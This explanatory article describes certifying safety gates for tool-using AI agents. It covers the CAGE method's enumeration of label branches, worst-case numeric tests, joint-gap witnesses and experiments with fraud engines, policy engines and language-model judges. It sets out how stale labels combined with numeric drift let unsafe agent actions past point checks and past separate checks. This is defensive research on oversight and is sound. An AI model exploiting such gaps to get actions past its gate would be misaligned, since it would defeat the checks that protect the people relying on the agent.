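# Certifying safety constraints case by case, and refusing when a case fails

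## What is certified, and what counts as a case

Many computer systems now approve payments, install software on servers or silence alarms without human approval. The data they act on can contain a wrong category, such as the name of a source that did not produce the record, or a number that is slightly off. Case-by-case certification decides whether an action is safe despite both kinds of error. The system lists every category the true record might have, proves for each one that the safety constraint holds over a whole range of numbers, and acts only if every proof succeeds. Otherwise, it refuses, refers the decision to a person or takes a safe default.

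The clearest recent statement of the method is *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), a July 2026 preprint that applies it to tool-using agents. In these programs, a language model calls an external tool, such as a database or a payment service, reads the result and proposes the next action, but a separate component decides whether to take it. The mathematics concerns only that component, so the method would work equally well in a program without a language model.

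### The payment example

A payment agent must decide whether to approve a transaction. It calls a risk-rating tool, which returns a source, "credit check", and a score of 0.46, where higher means riskier. The approval limit for credit check scores is 0.60, so the language model proposes to approve the transaction.

Two things may be wrong with this record. The label may be stale, and the score may actually come from a sanctions screen (a search for people and companies under legal sanctions), which has a limit of 0.52. The score may also be off by up to 0.10 in either direction. Delattre and colleagues use this example, with these numbers, to introduce their method.

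Both errors can happen without an attacker. Between the tool and the agent sit adapters, which translate between data formats, and caches, which store earlier answers, and either can attach an old label to a new number. Delattre and colleagues also list mismatched versions of a data format, an answer credited to the wrong tool, and a race in which a label changes after the program reads it but before it acts. They injected such faults themselves and did not measure how often they occur in working agents. Some ordinary rules do set limits that depend on a category. In French social housing, for example, the income ceiling varies by zone, with gaps of 5,029 to 34,543 euros in the cases they examined. They also searched for documented limits in agents' data pipelines that depend on the source of the data, as the payment limit does, but found none.

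### From the record to the guarantee

The input to a decision is a *record*, z = (s, x). The discrete part s holds the categories, and the continuous part x holds the numbers. Here s has a single field for the source, and x has a single score. For an agent that deploys software, s would include the environment (testing or live) and the reporting tool, and x would include a memory limit and a cost estimate.

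The *safety rule* Safe(z, a) takes a record and an action a, and gives 1 if the action is safe for that record and 0 if it is not. For the payment, the rule compares the score with a limit q that depends on the source:

Safe((s, x), approve) = 1 exactly when x ≤ q(s), where q(credit check) = 0.60 and q(sanctions screen) = 0.52.

Certification depends on the action as well as the record. A score of 0.70 rules out approving the payment under either source, but still allows sending it to a human reviewer.

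The *budget* (d, ε) states how wrong the observed record may be: at most d discrete fields differ from the truth, and the numbers are off by at most ε. For the payment, d = 1 and ε = 0.10. All records within the budget of the observed one make up its *neighbourhood*:

B(s, x) = {(s′, x′) : s′ differs from s in at most d fields, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The bars denote Euclidean distance, so when there are several numbers, ε limits their combined shift. Scores, delays and sums of money come in different units, so Delattre and colleagues rescale each field before applying the limit. They put bounded quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. For amounts and delays, which include a few enormous values, they take the logarithm first. Because ε applies to the rescaled values, an ε of 0.10 on a payment of 1,000 euros does not mean ten cents.

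A *branch*, or case, is one discrete part s′ that the true record might have, including the observed one. The payment has two branches, "credit check" and "sanctions screen", and its neighbourhood consists of all scores within 0.10 of 0.46 under either label. Different scores under the same label, such as 0.46 and 0.47, belong to one branch, and a proof for that branch has to cover the whole interval at once. Labels need separate treatment because nothing lies between a credit check and a sanctions screen, and switching from one to the other can change the limit by any amount.

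With d = 1, Delattre and colleagues count a label as a case only if a single plausible fault could produce it, which gave them between 8 and 18 branches per record. A forged identity from a hijacked tool falls outside the budget, so the certificate does not cover it.

The *gate* allows or refuses a proposed action. A *point check* evaluates the safety rule on the observed record alone, so it compares 0.46 with 0.60 and allows the payment. Delattre and colleagues find that existing gates for agents use point checks, and that most permission systems decide even earlier, before the tool has returned anything. Deciding that early fails when safety depends on what the tool returns, because a gate that never reads the record gives the same verdict on a record that makes the action safe and one that makes it unsafe, and must be wrong on one of them. Delattre and colleagues generated 10,000 matched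 pairs of records in each of three simulated domains, and the right decision differed between the two records in 42.5 to 45.6 per cent of the pairs. That share depends on how they generated the data, so it is weak evidence about live systems, but a single such pair is enough to show that a gate that never reads the record can be wrong.

A certifying gate has to satisfy a stronger condition than a point check:

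Allow(z, a) = 1 ⇒ Safe(z′, a) = 1 for every z′ in B(z).

If the gate allows the action, the action is safe for every record that the observed one might represent. A refusal does not prove that the action is unsafe. The guarantee covers every combination of labels and scores that z′ can take, so checking the labels and then the scores separately is not enough to establish it.

A *certificate* is a proof that the right-hand side holds for a given record and action. Safety engineers also use the word in another sense. In *Certified Control*, a design for self-driving cars by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), a certificate is a bundle of evidence. The car's main controller selects signed sensor readings that show the road ahead is clear, and a small trusted monitor checks them before it allows the action. The design exploits the fact that checking an answer usually takes less work than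 finding one. The payment gate has the same advantage because it only tests the action the agent proposes and never searches for a good one.

### The procedure and its origins

The procedure has three steps:

1. List every branch within the budget.
2. In each branch run a *branch test*, which checks that the safety rule holds for every number within ε of the observed one.
3. Allow the action only if every branch passes.

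A single failed branch causes a refusal, however many others pass. The procedure assigns no probabilities to the branches, so even an unlikely branch causes a refusal if it fails.

Steps 1 and 3 are a proof by cases. A mathematician proves a statement this way by dividing all the possibilities into finitely many cases and proving the statement in each. The number of cases can be large (the 1976 proof that four colours suffice for any map had 1,834, most of them checked by computer), but the list must cover every possibility. For the gate, this means the true label must be on the list.

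The declared budget is modelled on robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, trace to work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s. The older stochastic approach describes unknown data by a probability distribution. Robust optimisation replaces the distribution with a set U and requires a decision y to satisfy f(y, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U. The user has to specify that set, as *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) points out. The field also has a "budget of uncertainty". In one portfolio model, the returns on n assets may all fall short of their expected values, but the scaled shortfalls may add up to no more than Γ. Setting Γ = 0 assumes no shortfalls, while Γ = n allows every asset to reach its largest shortfall at once. The payment gate's d limits wrong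 labels in much the same way.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on ten assets and 300 months of returns. On the original data, the stochastic model did best and the Γ portfolios looked conservative. When they randomly changed each return by up to 2 per cent, at least one robust model beat the stochastic one every time, and the Γ model's results hardly changed. They ran only one random trial, though they call the outcome typical.

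The branch test comes from research on neural networks. Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and defences that withstood known attacks repeatedly failed against new ones. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) used techniques from robust optimisation to prove that no change within a given radius could alter the network's answer. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they trained a network whose test error provably stays below 5.8 per cent when each pixel changes by at most 0.1.

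Later work addressed discrete changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, asked whether a text classifier would give the same output after typing errors or synonym substitutions. In principle they could have tried every variant, but up to three typos on neighbouring keys give 2,951 variants of one short sentence, so they computed a single bound that covers them all. A payment record has few fields with few admissible values, so checking every variant one by one remains practical. Delattre and colleagues say that their technical components are established. They claim that the new parts are the joint treatment of labels and numbers in an authorisation decision, the proof that separate checks are not enough, and their measurements.

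### Sound, complete and deterministic

A proof method is sound if every statement it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, applies both terms to the verification of neural networks, and they also apply to gates. A gate is *sound* if it never allows an action that is unsafe somewhere in the neighbourhood, and *complete* if it allows every action that is safe throughout the neighbourhood. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that refuses everything is sound. Jackson and colleagues point out that a monitor for cars could similarly avoid every collision by never letting the vehicle move.

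Wong and Kolter's detector is sound but incomplete. It flags every adversarial input within its radius, but also some harmless ones. The set of outputs the network can reach has a complicated shape, so they enclose it in a larger, simpler set and check that instead. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, neither does the true set. If it does contain one, the network may still be unable to produce it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains that a refusal from such a method can therefore mean either that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose to certify it. Complete verification removes this ambiguity, but it is NP-complete for neural networks, so the known exact methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size. A rule that compares one score with one limit can be checked exactly without this difficulty.

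Papers name the errors inconsistently. Li and colleagues count a correct certification as a true positive, so a sound method has no false positives. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* counts a violation as the positive, so the same method has no false negatives. The term *false allow* avoids this confusion. It means an allowed action that is unsafe under the safety rule somewhere in the neighbourhood.

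A *deterministic* certificate has no confidence level. Li and colleagues call a method deterministic if it never certifies an input that has an unsafe neighbour, and probabilistic if it may do so with some small probability, such as 0.1 per cent. According to *BEAVER* (2025), guarantees for language models have mostly been statistical and based on sampling. The paper presents a deterministic alternative.

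A decision rule that looks almost the same as the payment gate's can give a probabilistic guarantee instead. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, study agents whose long-term memory may be out of date. For example, an agent may remember a folder as disposable after someone has turned it into a shared one. Their agent acts only if the action is safe in every plausible "world". They calibrate the set of plausible worlds on past cases so that it contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The chance of an unsafe action is then at most α, or at most α + β if the list of candidate worlds omits the true one with probability β. In their own simulator, with α = 0.05, the agent acted unsafely in 2.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 41.2 per cent for an agent that trusted the single most plausible world. The payment gate has no α because its designer declares the admissible labels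 and the margin of 0.10 in advance, and the proof takes them as given.

The guarantee holds only if the declaration is true. If the true score were 0.15 away from the observed one, the gate could allow an unsafe payment even with a correct proof. The guarantee also depends on probability, because Delattre and colleagues set ε = 0.10 from injected faults, so that it covers 95 per cent of the numerical errors they measured for the faults the budget is meant to include. Control engineers accept different conditions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that worst-case certificates for controlled machines require known dynamics or extra regularity conditions.

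The running program must also match the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that neural-network verifiers can be sound in theory and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces, because rounding depends on the environment the network runs in. Its authors knew of no verifier without this flaw.

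## Why the discrete and continuous parts must be checked together

A simpler gate could check for the two kinds of error separately. A *label check* would keep the observed score and try every admissible label. A *number check* would keep the observed label and cover every score within ε. Each check correctly certifies an action against one kind of error, but an action that passes both may still be unsafe when the label and score are both wrong.

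The payment example shows that a payment can pass the label check and the number check separately and still be unsafe. The observed score of 0.46 is below the limits for both a credit check (0.60) and a sanctions screen (0.52), so the label check passes. The score could be as high as 0.56, but that is still below the observed label's limit of 0.60, so the number check passes too. If the label is stale and the true score is 0.56, however, the limit of 0.52 applies and the payment is unsafe.

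The two checks and the joint certificate make these claims:

- Label check: Safe((s′, x), a) = 1 for every admissible s′.
- Number check: Safe((s, x′), a) = 1 for every x′ within ε of x.
- Joint certificate: Safe((s′, x′), a) = 1 for every admissible s′ and every x′ within ε of x.

We can picture the neighbourhood as a grid with one row for each label and one column for each possible score. The number check covers the observed row, and the label check covers the observed column. Neither covers the rest of the grid, where both the label and the score differ from the observed ones.

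### The interval where separate checks fail

Delattre and colleagues call a record a *joint-gap witness* if it passes both separate checks but fails the joint one. They prove that such records exist, so two separate certificates do not guarantee a joint certificate. One example is enough to prove this, but they also find every witness for a rule with one score and two limits.

Suppose the observed label has the limit q and the other admissible label has a stricter limit, q − Δ. Then:

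1. The number check passes if the highest possible score meets the looser limit: x + ε ≤ q, or x ≤ q − ε.
2. The label check passes if the observed score meets the stricter limit: x ≤ q − Δ.
3. The joint certificate fails if the highest possible score breaks the stricter limit: x + ε > q − Δ, or x > q − Δ − ε.

All three conditions hold exactly when x lies in the interval

(q − Δ − ε, min(q − ε, q − Δ)].

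The upper end equals q − max(Δ, ε). Subtracting the lower end gives the interval's length, Δ + ε − max(Δ, ε) = min(Δ, ε). The interval therefore contains some scores whenever the limits differ and the numbers can drift.

For the payment, q = 0.60, Δ = 0.08 and ε = 0.10. The interval runs from 0.42 to 0.50, has a length of 0.08 and contains the observed score of 0.46. A score of exactly 0.42 is not a witness, because it can rise only to 0.52, which still meets the stricter limit. The full set of verdicts for a record labelled "credit check" is:

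| Observed score | Point check | Label check | Number check | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.42 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Above 0.42, up to 0.50 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.52 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Above 0.52, up to 0.60 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Above 0.60 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The separate checks are still better than a point check. A point check gives false allows for all scores between 0.42 and 0.60, while a gate that requires both separate checks gives them only between 0.42 and 0.50. The remaining errors occur because the number check adds the margin of 0.10 but uses the looser limit, while the label check uses the stricter limit but adds no margin. The joint certificate adds the margin and uses the stricter limit, so it compares 0.56 with 0.52 and refuses.

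### When separate checks are enough

There are no witnesses if every branch has the same limit, because Δ is then zero, or if the numbers are exact, because ε is then zero. Separate checks also suffice if the observed label already has the strictest limit. If the recorded label is "sanctions screen" and the true source may be a credit check, any score that stays below 0.52 also stays below 0.60, so the number check alone is enough. With these two labels, witnesses can therefore exist only when the recorded label is "credit check".

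Separate checks are also safe when a rule joins a condition on the labels and a condition on the numbers with "and". Suppose a payment is safe if the payee is on an approved list and the amount is at most 1,000 euros. If the label check proves that every admissible payee is on the list, and the number check proves that every possible amount is within the limit, then every combination of payee and amount satisfies the rule.

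This argument fails if the rule joins its conditions with "or" instead of "and". For example, a payment of 950 euros to an approved payee might have the wrong payee listed, and its amount might be off by 100 euros. The number check passes because an approved payee may receive any amount, and the label check passes because anyone may receive 950 euros. But if both fields are wrong, the payment could be 1,050 euros to an unapproved payee, which breaks the rule.

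### Earlier work on combined errors

Research on image classifiers had already found that protection against each of two kinds of change separately may not protect against both together. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, considered an attacker who mixes two kinds of change but must split one budget between them, for example using 30 per cent of the first allowance and 70 per cent of the second. They proved, however, that a linear classifier which withstands two kinds of pixel noise separately also withstands every such mixture. Each kind of noise affects a linear classifier in proportion to its size, so the effect of a mixture is at most a weighted average of the effects of the two kinds at full allowance, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

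The result does not carry over to the payment gate because a label cannot be partly wrong, and the budget (d, ε) allows a wrong label and the full numerical error at the same time. The result can also fail when the budget is shared. In a simple statistical model, Tramèr and Boneh proved that an attacker who combines pixel noise with small rotations and shifts of the image can defeat a linear classifier more often than one who must choose one kind of change for each image.

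Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that sharing a budget limits the attacker unreasonably, and they allowed both kinds of change at full strength. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using whichever kind of change hurt it more on each image. It classified 47.9 per cent of images correctly under noise alone and 76.1 per cent under rotations and shifts alone, but only 7.0 per cent under both. Including combined changes in training raised the last figure to 33.3 per cent. These results come from particular attacks on a learned classifier, so they prove nothing about written rules, but they show independently that combined changes can do far more damage than either kind alone.

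The closest precursor to the payment theorem is *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *CAGE*. It studies safety filters that read text and images together, and proves that separate certificates for the words and the pixels do not combine in general. Its certificates apply to classifiers that average their answers over many noisy copies of the input. The paper also examines cases where the text and the image are each harmless but the pair is not. These made up only 7.5 per cent of 1,680 samples in MM-SafetyBench, a public safety benchmark, and the paper describes such failures as "relatively rare in broad benchmarks". This figure does not measure how often joint-gap witnesses occur, because it concerns the content of the parts and involves no errors in the input.

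### How often witnesses occur

In *CAGE*, Delattre and colleagues counted witnesses in several settings, usually with d = 1 and ε = 0.10. In two of the settings, they applied a rule they wrote themselves to real measurements. The first uses IEEE-CIS, a public collection of card transactions, and its rule sets risk limits 0.08 apart for two sources. The second uses about 58,000 processor-load readings from Amazon's cloud servers, with limits 0.08 apart for test and live servers.

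For the French housing ceilings, they used the rule unchanged from OpenFisca, a project that translates legislation into program code. They generated 20,000 cases and assumed that any of the rule's five zones could be the true one.

They also wrote code for published thresholds in European payment rules and American anti-money-laundering rules. Finally, they simulated records from finance, server monitoring and security operations, and used Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates written rules, to determine which actions were safe.

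| Setting | Origin of the rule | Witnesses as a share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| French housing ceilings | existing law, unchanged | 3.5% (ε = 0.03), 8.9% (ε = 0.10) |
| Card transactions | written for the test | 6.4% |
| Payment and money-laundering thresholds | published limits, coded for the test | 6.5–9.8% |
| Server telemetry | written for the test | 10.9% |
| Simulated records | written for the test | 10–12% |

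The figure for card transactions is uncertain. The 6.4 per cent comes from a sample of 10,000 records. A separate analysis of about 295,000 records with the same gap and drift gives 3.3 per cent, slightly below the 3.5 to 12 per cent that Delattre and colleagues report for natural data.

The larger analysis also varied the gap Δ between the two limits while keeping ε at 0.10:

| Gap between limits (Δ) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
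|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses, card transactions | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Witnesses, server telemetry | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

In both rows, the share of witnesses stops growing once Δ exceeds ε, as expected if it depends on the interval's length, min(Δ, ε). Delattre and colleagues report correlations of 1.0 and 0.96 between the share and this length. The share also depends on how many records fall inside the interval. In the server data, widening the gap from 0.05 to 0.08 makes the interval 1.6 times as long but produces about nine times as many witnesses, so the added stretch must contain many readings.

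The share of witnesses is not an accident rate either, because a witness leads to an unsafe action only if the label is wrong and the number has also moved far enough in the harmful direction. For the payment at 0.46, the true score would have to be above 0.52. When Delattre and colleagues injected faults that produced a wrong label, the numbers did not change, so a harmful combination would need a second error at the same time.

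The main objection to these figures is that most of the rules were written for the test. Anyone who sets limits 0.08 apart for two sources will find witnesses if enough scores lie in the right range. The frequencies therefore depend on a gap that Delattre and colleagues chose, and cannot show how many working agents have such a rule.

Delattre and colleagues looked for real examples in registries of tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Among 622 tools that return structured data, they found 31 whose output might support a limit that depends on the source of the data. A stricter review left one with the right structure, and none of the 31 documented such a limit. They also scanned about 1,424 policies for cloud systems and found 39 numerical limits, none of which depended on the source.

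Limits that depend on some other category are easier to find. They appear in 9 of 132 OpenFisca models and in 8 of 162 decision tables from a public test suite. Microsoft's Azure cloud also has rules in which the required size of an encryption key depends on its type. In the OpenFisca models and the decision tables, though, the category always describes the person or case the decision is about, such as the zone where a household lives. The theorem applies equally to a wrongly recorded zone, but these examples do not support the scenario in which a pipeline attaches the wrong source to a score.

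The searches covered public material, and a bank has little reason to publish its approval limits in a tool description, so finding no examples there is only weak evidence that none exist. Delattre and colleagues claim that the pattern exists in real rules and can cause unsafe actions in a running system, and that they have explained how. They do not claim to know how common it is in deployed agents.

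### What different gates do with these records

On the French housing rule, 1,773 of the 20,000 cases were witnesses at ε = 0.10. A point check granted all of them, and the joint certificate granted none. Both results follow from the definition of a witness, so the test contributes only the count, which shows that an ordinary legal rule can produce many such cases without any adjustment.

A more practical test used Marble, an open-source engine that banks and payment companies can use to detect fraud and money laundering. Delattre and colleagues entered their own two-limit rule and ran real card transactions through the engine. For each witness, Marble approved the original record and the versions with only the label or only the number changed, but sent the version with both changes to review.

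They then built a pipeline that gave Marble the outdated, looser label, and submitted 100 witnesses. With no other gate, Marble approved and stored all 100, although each was unsafe for the worst record within the budget. When the joint certificate was placed before Marble, the pipeline submitted none of them, while all 100 safe transactions used for comparison went through. When the researchers gave Marble 40 of the worst-case records directly, it sent all of them to review. Marble applied its rule correctly, and the unsafe approvals came from the records it received.

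The theorem predicts that a gate requiring both separate certificates will also fail on witnesses. Delattre and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that could approve payments or silence server alarms, running 300 episodes for each task and type of attack. With the separate certificates, unsafe actions occurred in 100 per cent of the payment episodes and 40 per cent of the alarm episodes, the same rates as with no gate, while no unsafe actions occurred with the joint certificate.

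They reproduced the pattern in Kyverno, which enforces rules on Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. The cost limits there were 0.80 and 0.50, so Δ was 0.30 and the witnesses lay between 0.40 and 0.50. Because Δ was larger than ε, the interval had length ε, as the formula requires. Kyverno accepted each single change to these records but rejected the combined change.

Other kinds of defence do not necessarily close the gap. CaMeL, a system that tracks where an agent's data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it, accepted a witness because it came from a trusted source. CaMeL also blocked a value planted by an attacker. The joint certificate would have allowed that value because it was safe under the payment rule. The two methods address different problems, and a system could use both.

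Delattre and colleagues also asked whether a language model could replace the certificate. They used every card record that is safe as observed but unsafe somewhere in its neighbourhood, which is a wider set than the witnesses alone. In the table of payment verdicts above, these are the records with scores above 0.42 and up to 0.60. A sound gate has to refuse all of them.

Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, allowed 92 per cent of the set when given only the observed record. This is weak evidence against the model, because each record was safe as observed and "allow" was the right answer to the question. A fairer test added the exact budget and an instruction to consider the worst case. The model then allowed 44 per cent on average, but the share ranged from none to all of the records across three harmless rewordings of the instruction.

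Qwen3.6, a newer model with 36 billion parameters, allowed 14 per cent on average when it had the budget. With randomness in its answers switched off, it allowed 62 per cent under one wording and none under the other two, so the wording caused the difference.

Both models are small by current standards, so the results do not show that a stronger model would fail. The calculation is simple, and a model with access to a calculator or a short program could list the labels and test the highest score against each limit. Delattre and colleagues accept this, and point out that such a judge would reproduce the case-by-case check.

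## Listing the branches and testing each one exactly

If the safety rule exists as readable code, a program can compute the joint certificate exactly, without random samples or a learned model. Delattre and colleagues call this version of their method CAGE-Exact. It reads the rule to find which limits apply in each branch, then tests those limits at the worst-case values within the budget.

### Building the list

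The budget already implies a distance D(s, s′) between discrete parts, namely the number of fields in which they differ. The branches are all the discrete parts within distance d of the observed one:

N_d(s) = {s′ : D(s, s′) ≤ d}.

With d = 1, the program includes the observed discrete part as one branch, then creates the others by changing one field at a time to each of its other admissible values. If field i has nᵢ admissible values, this gives 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) branches. For example, a record with two possible environments, four reporting tools and three policy versions has 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7 branches. With d = 2, the program also changes every pair of fields, which brings the total to 18.

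As before, a value is admissible only if a plausible fault could produce it. If any edit counted, a text field could hold any string and the list of branches would be endless. In an example from Delattre and colleagues, an agent deploys software using a record built by a chain of tools that compare configurations, scan for policy violations, estimate costs and score risks. A stale cache could swap "test" for "live", or mislabel an outside report as coming from the comparison tool, so both changes belong on the list. A field that no fault could change adds no branches.

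The faults they injected into their own test systems show which errors a list of branches can cover:

| Fault | Effect on the record | Branches to add |
|---|---|---|
| Stale source label | an old source is attached to a new score | the other possible sources |
| Confused policy version | the wrong set of limits applies | the other versions |
| Label changes between reading and acting | the environment is out of date | the other environments |
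| Mismatched data formats | numbers end up in the wrong fields | none |
| Two cache entries with the same key | the numbers belong to another record | none |

The last two faults don't change the labels and usually change the numbers by more than ε, so other checks have to catch them before the record reaches the gate. The three label faults each change only one field, so d = 1 covers them. If one fault could change two fields, the designer would need d = 2 or a separate entry for that combination.

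Superfluous branches do not make the gate unsound, but they can cause needless refusals. When Delattre and colleagues added superfluous branches to a list of three, the share of provably safe decisions that the gate allowed fell from 17.2 per cent to 10.9 per cent with one extra branch, 1.2 per cent with four and 0.2 per cent with eight.

### The worst point in a branch

Within a branch the categories are fixed, and many rules then reduce to *affine constraints*, which compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a limit:

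w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k ≤ b.

The weights w and the limit b may depend on the branch and the action. The payment rule is the simplest case, with one number, a weight of 1 and a limit of 0.60 or 0.52. A lower limit such as x ≥ 0.2 can be rewritten in the same form as −x ≤ −0.2, and a permitted range is two constraints. CAGE-Exact handles any rule that reduces in every branch to a finite list of affine constraints joined by "and".

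Each constraint has to hold for infinitely many possible values of the numbers, but a single comparison settles it:

w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w_k²).

The proof has four steps:

1. Write a possible true value as x′ = x + u, where the error u has length at most ε. Then w·x′ = w·x + w·u.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·u ≤ ‖w‖‖u‖ ≤ ε‖w‖. The weighted sum therefore never exceeds w·x + ε‖w‖.
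3. The error u = εw/‖w‖ has length ε and gives w·u = ε‖w‖, so the sum can reach this value. The constraint holds for every possible x′ exactly when this maximum is at most b. (If every weight is zero, the numbers do not matter and the program only checks 0 ≤ b.)
4. Several constraints joined by "and" hold everywhere exactly when each one holds everywhere. The program can therefore test them one at a time, even if their worst points differ.

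Step 2 makes the test sound, and step 3 makes it complete. Whenever the test fails, step 3 also produces a specific record within the budget that breaks the rule, so a human reviewer can inspect that record.

With m constraints on k numbers, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of branches times m times k. Seven branches with three constraints on four numbers need 84 multiplications, if the program has stored the lengths ‖w‖ in advance. Delattre and colleagues measured less than a microsecond per decision for a compiled rule with a single threshold, and a median of 38.8 microseconds for larger rules in ordinary Python. Their language model took about 2.5 seconds to produce its output, so the gate adds almost nothing to the wait.

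### A worked example

Suppose an agent tries to start a program on a server, and the safety rule limits the load score 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ is the share of memory in use and x₂ is the share of processor time. The limit is 5.0 on test servers, 4.5 on internal servers and 4.2 on live servers. The record has the label "test server" and (x₁, x₂) = (0.6, 0.5), but the true label may be either of the other two, and ε = 0.10.

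The observed score is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.8, which meets all three limits. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the error can raise the score by at most 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. The worst score is therefore 4.3, at (0.66, 0.58).

| Branch | Limit | Observed score | Worst score | Verdict | Largest passing ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | pass | 0.24 |
| Internal server | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | pass | 0.14 |
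| Live server | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | fail | 0.08 |

The live-server branch fails, so the gate refuses. This record is also a joint-gap witness because 3.8 is acceptable under every label and 4.3 is acceptable under the observed label.

The last column is (b − w·x)/‖w‖, the distance from the observed numbers to the nearest point where the limit is reached. The smallest entry, 0.08, is the largest error at which the gate would allow the action if a fresh measurement gave the same numbers.

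### Boxes and ellipsoids

So far, ε has limited the combined error in all the numbers, so the possible values form a ball. If each number has its own error limit εᵢ and all of them may be wrong by the full amount at once, the possible values form a box. Each error can then raise the sum independently, and together they can raise it by as much as Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|.

An ellipsoid also gives each number its own scale rᵢ but limits the combined error by requiring Σ(uᵢ/rᵢ)² ≤ 1. Dividing each error by its scale turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1 and each weight wᵢ into rᵢwᵢ. The proof above then applies, so the maximum increase is √Σ(rᵢwᵢ)².

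In general, the program replaces ‖w‖ with the *dual norm* of the norm that measures the error. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·u over all errors u of size at most 1.

The choice of shape can change the verdict on the server record:

| Shape | Permitted error | Worst score | Branches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | combined error up to 0.10 | 4.30 | test, internal |
| Box | each number off by up to 0.10 | 4.50 | test, internal (exactly at the limit) |
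| Ellipsoid | scales of 0.10 for memory and 0.05 for processor time | 4.16 | all three |

The ellipsoid passes because it assumes a more accurate processor reading, and the designer needs evidence for that assumption. To compare the shapes fairly, Delattre and colleagues sized each one to cover about 95 per cent of the same injected faults. On a rule with six numbers, the gate allowed 45 per cent of safe decisions with a ball, 48 per cent with a box and 62 per cent with an ellipsoid. In their card data, the typical upper error of one field was 2.9 times that of another. A ball has to be wide enough for the less accurate field, so it also allows for errors in the more accurate one that hardly ever happen.

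### When the rule contains "or" or a product

An "or" between categories is easy to handle. Under a rule such as "a credit check with a score up to 0.60, or a sanctions screen with a score up to 0.52", only one limit applies once the program has fixed the label. An "or" between numerical conditions is harder, and simple adaptations of the test can pass cases that should fail or fail cases that should pass.

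Suppose an action is safe if x₁ ≤ 0.50 or x₂ ≤ 0.50, and the observed record is (0.45, 0.45). If the program requires one of the conditions to pass the worst-point test by itself, the gate refuses at ε = 0.06, because either number could rise to 0.51 and so both conditions fail. But the action is unsafe only if both numbers exceed 0.50 together, which takes a combined error of more than 0.07. The action is therefore safe throughout the neighbourhood, and the refusal is unnecessary.

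The program might instead evaluate the whole rule at the worst point of each condition. With ε = 0.10, these points are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), and the rule accepts both. But (0.52, 0.52) also lies within the budget and breaks the rule, so this version gives a false allow.

An exact test measures the distance from the record to the unsafe region. Here, that region consists of all points where both numbers exceed 0.50, and its nearest corner is about 0.071 from the record, so the action is safe for ε = 0.06 and unsafe for ε = 0.10. For any combination of affine constraints with "and" and "or", the program can split the unsafe region into finitely many pieces with flat sides and compute the distance to each using standard convex optimisation methods. Nested conditions can make the number of pieces grow exponentially.

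Splitting also handles limits that depend on a number, such as a stricter score limit for payments above 1,000 euros. The program divides the range of amounts at 1,000 and tests each part under its own limit. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) uses similar geometry to check business rules written as tables. It treats each row as a box in the space of possible inputs, so contradictory or redundant rows appear as overlapping boxes and missing rules as uncovered space. This check finds defects in the table but does not detect errors in individual records.

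The formula for the worst point fails when a rule contains products or other non-linear terms. Suppose the rule requires x₁x₂ ≤ 0.27, the record is again (0.45, 0.45), and ε = 0.10. If the program replaces the product with its linear approximation at the observed record, it computes a worst value of 0.266 and allows the action. The true worst value, at about (0.521, 0.521), is 0.271, which exceeds the limit.

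Rescaling the data can introduce this problem into a rule that looks linear. For example, a limit on the sum of two amounts is not linear in their logarithms, though a limit on a single amount still is, because "amount ≤ 1,000" and "log(amount) ≤ log(1,000)" mean the same thing.

### Handing a branch to a solver

For rules like these, the program can use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies the technique to legislation, describes the usual procedure. The program negates the constraint and uses the solver to search for an input that satisfies the negation. If none exists, the constraint always holds.

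For the payment at 0.46, the question would be whether there are a label s′ and a score x′ such that

s′ is "credit check" or "sanctions screen", |x′ − 0.46| ≤ 0.10, and x′ > q(s′).

The solver could return a sanctions screen and a score of 0.56. A single query covers both branches here, so the solver can also enumerate them. If the solver proves that no answer exists, the gate may allow the action. If the solver times out or returns "unknown", the gate has no proof and must refuse.

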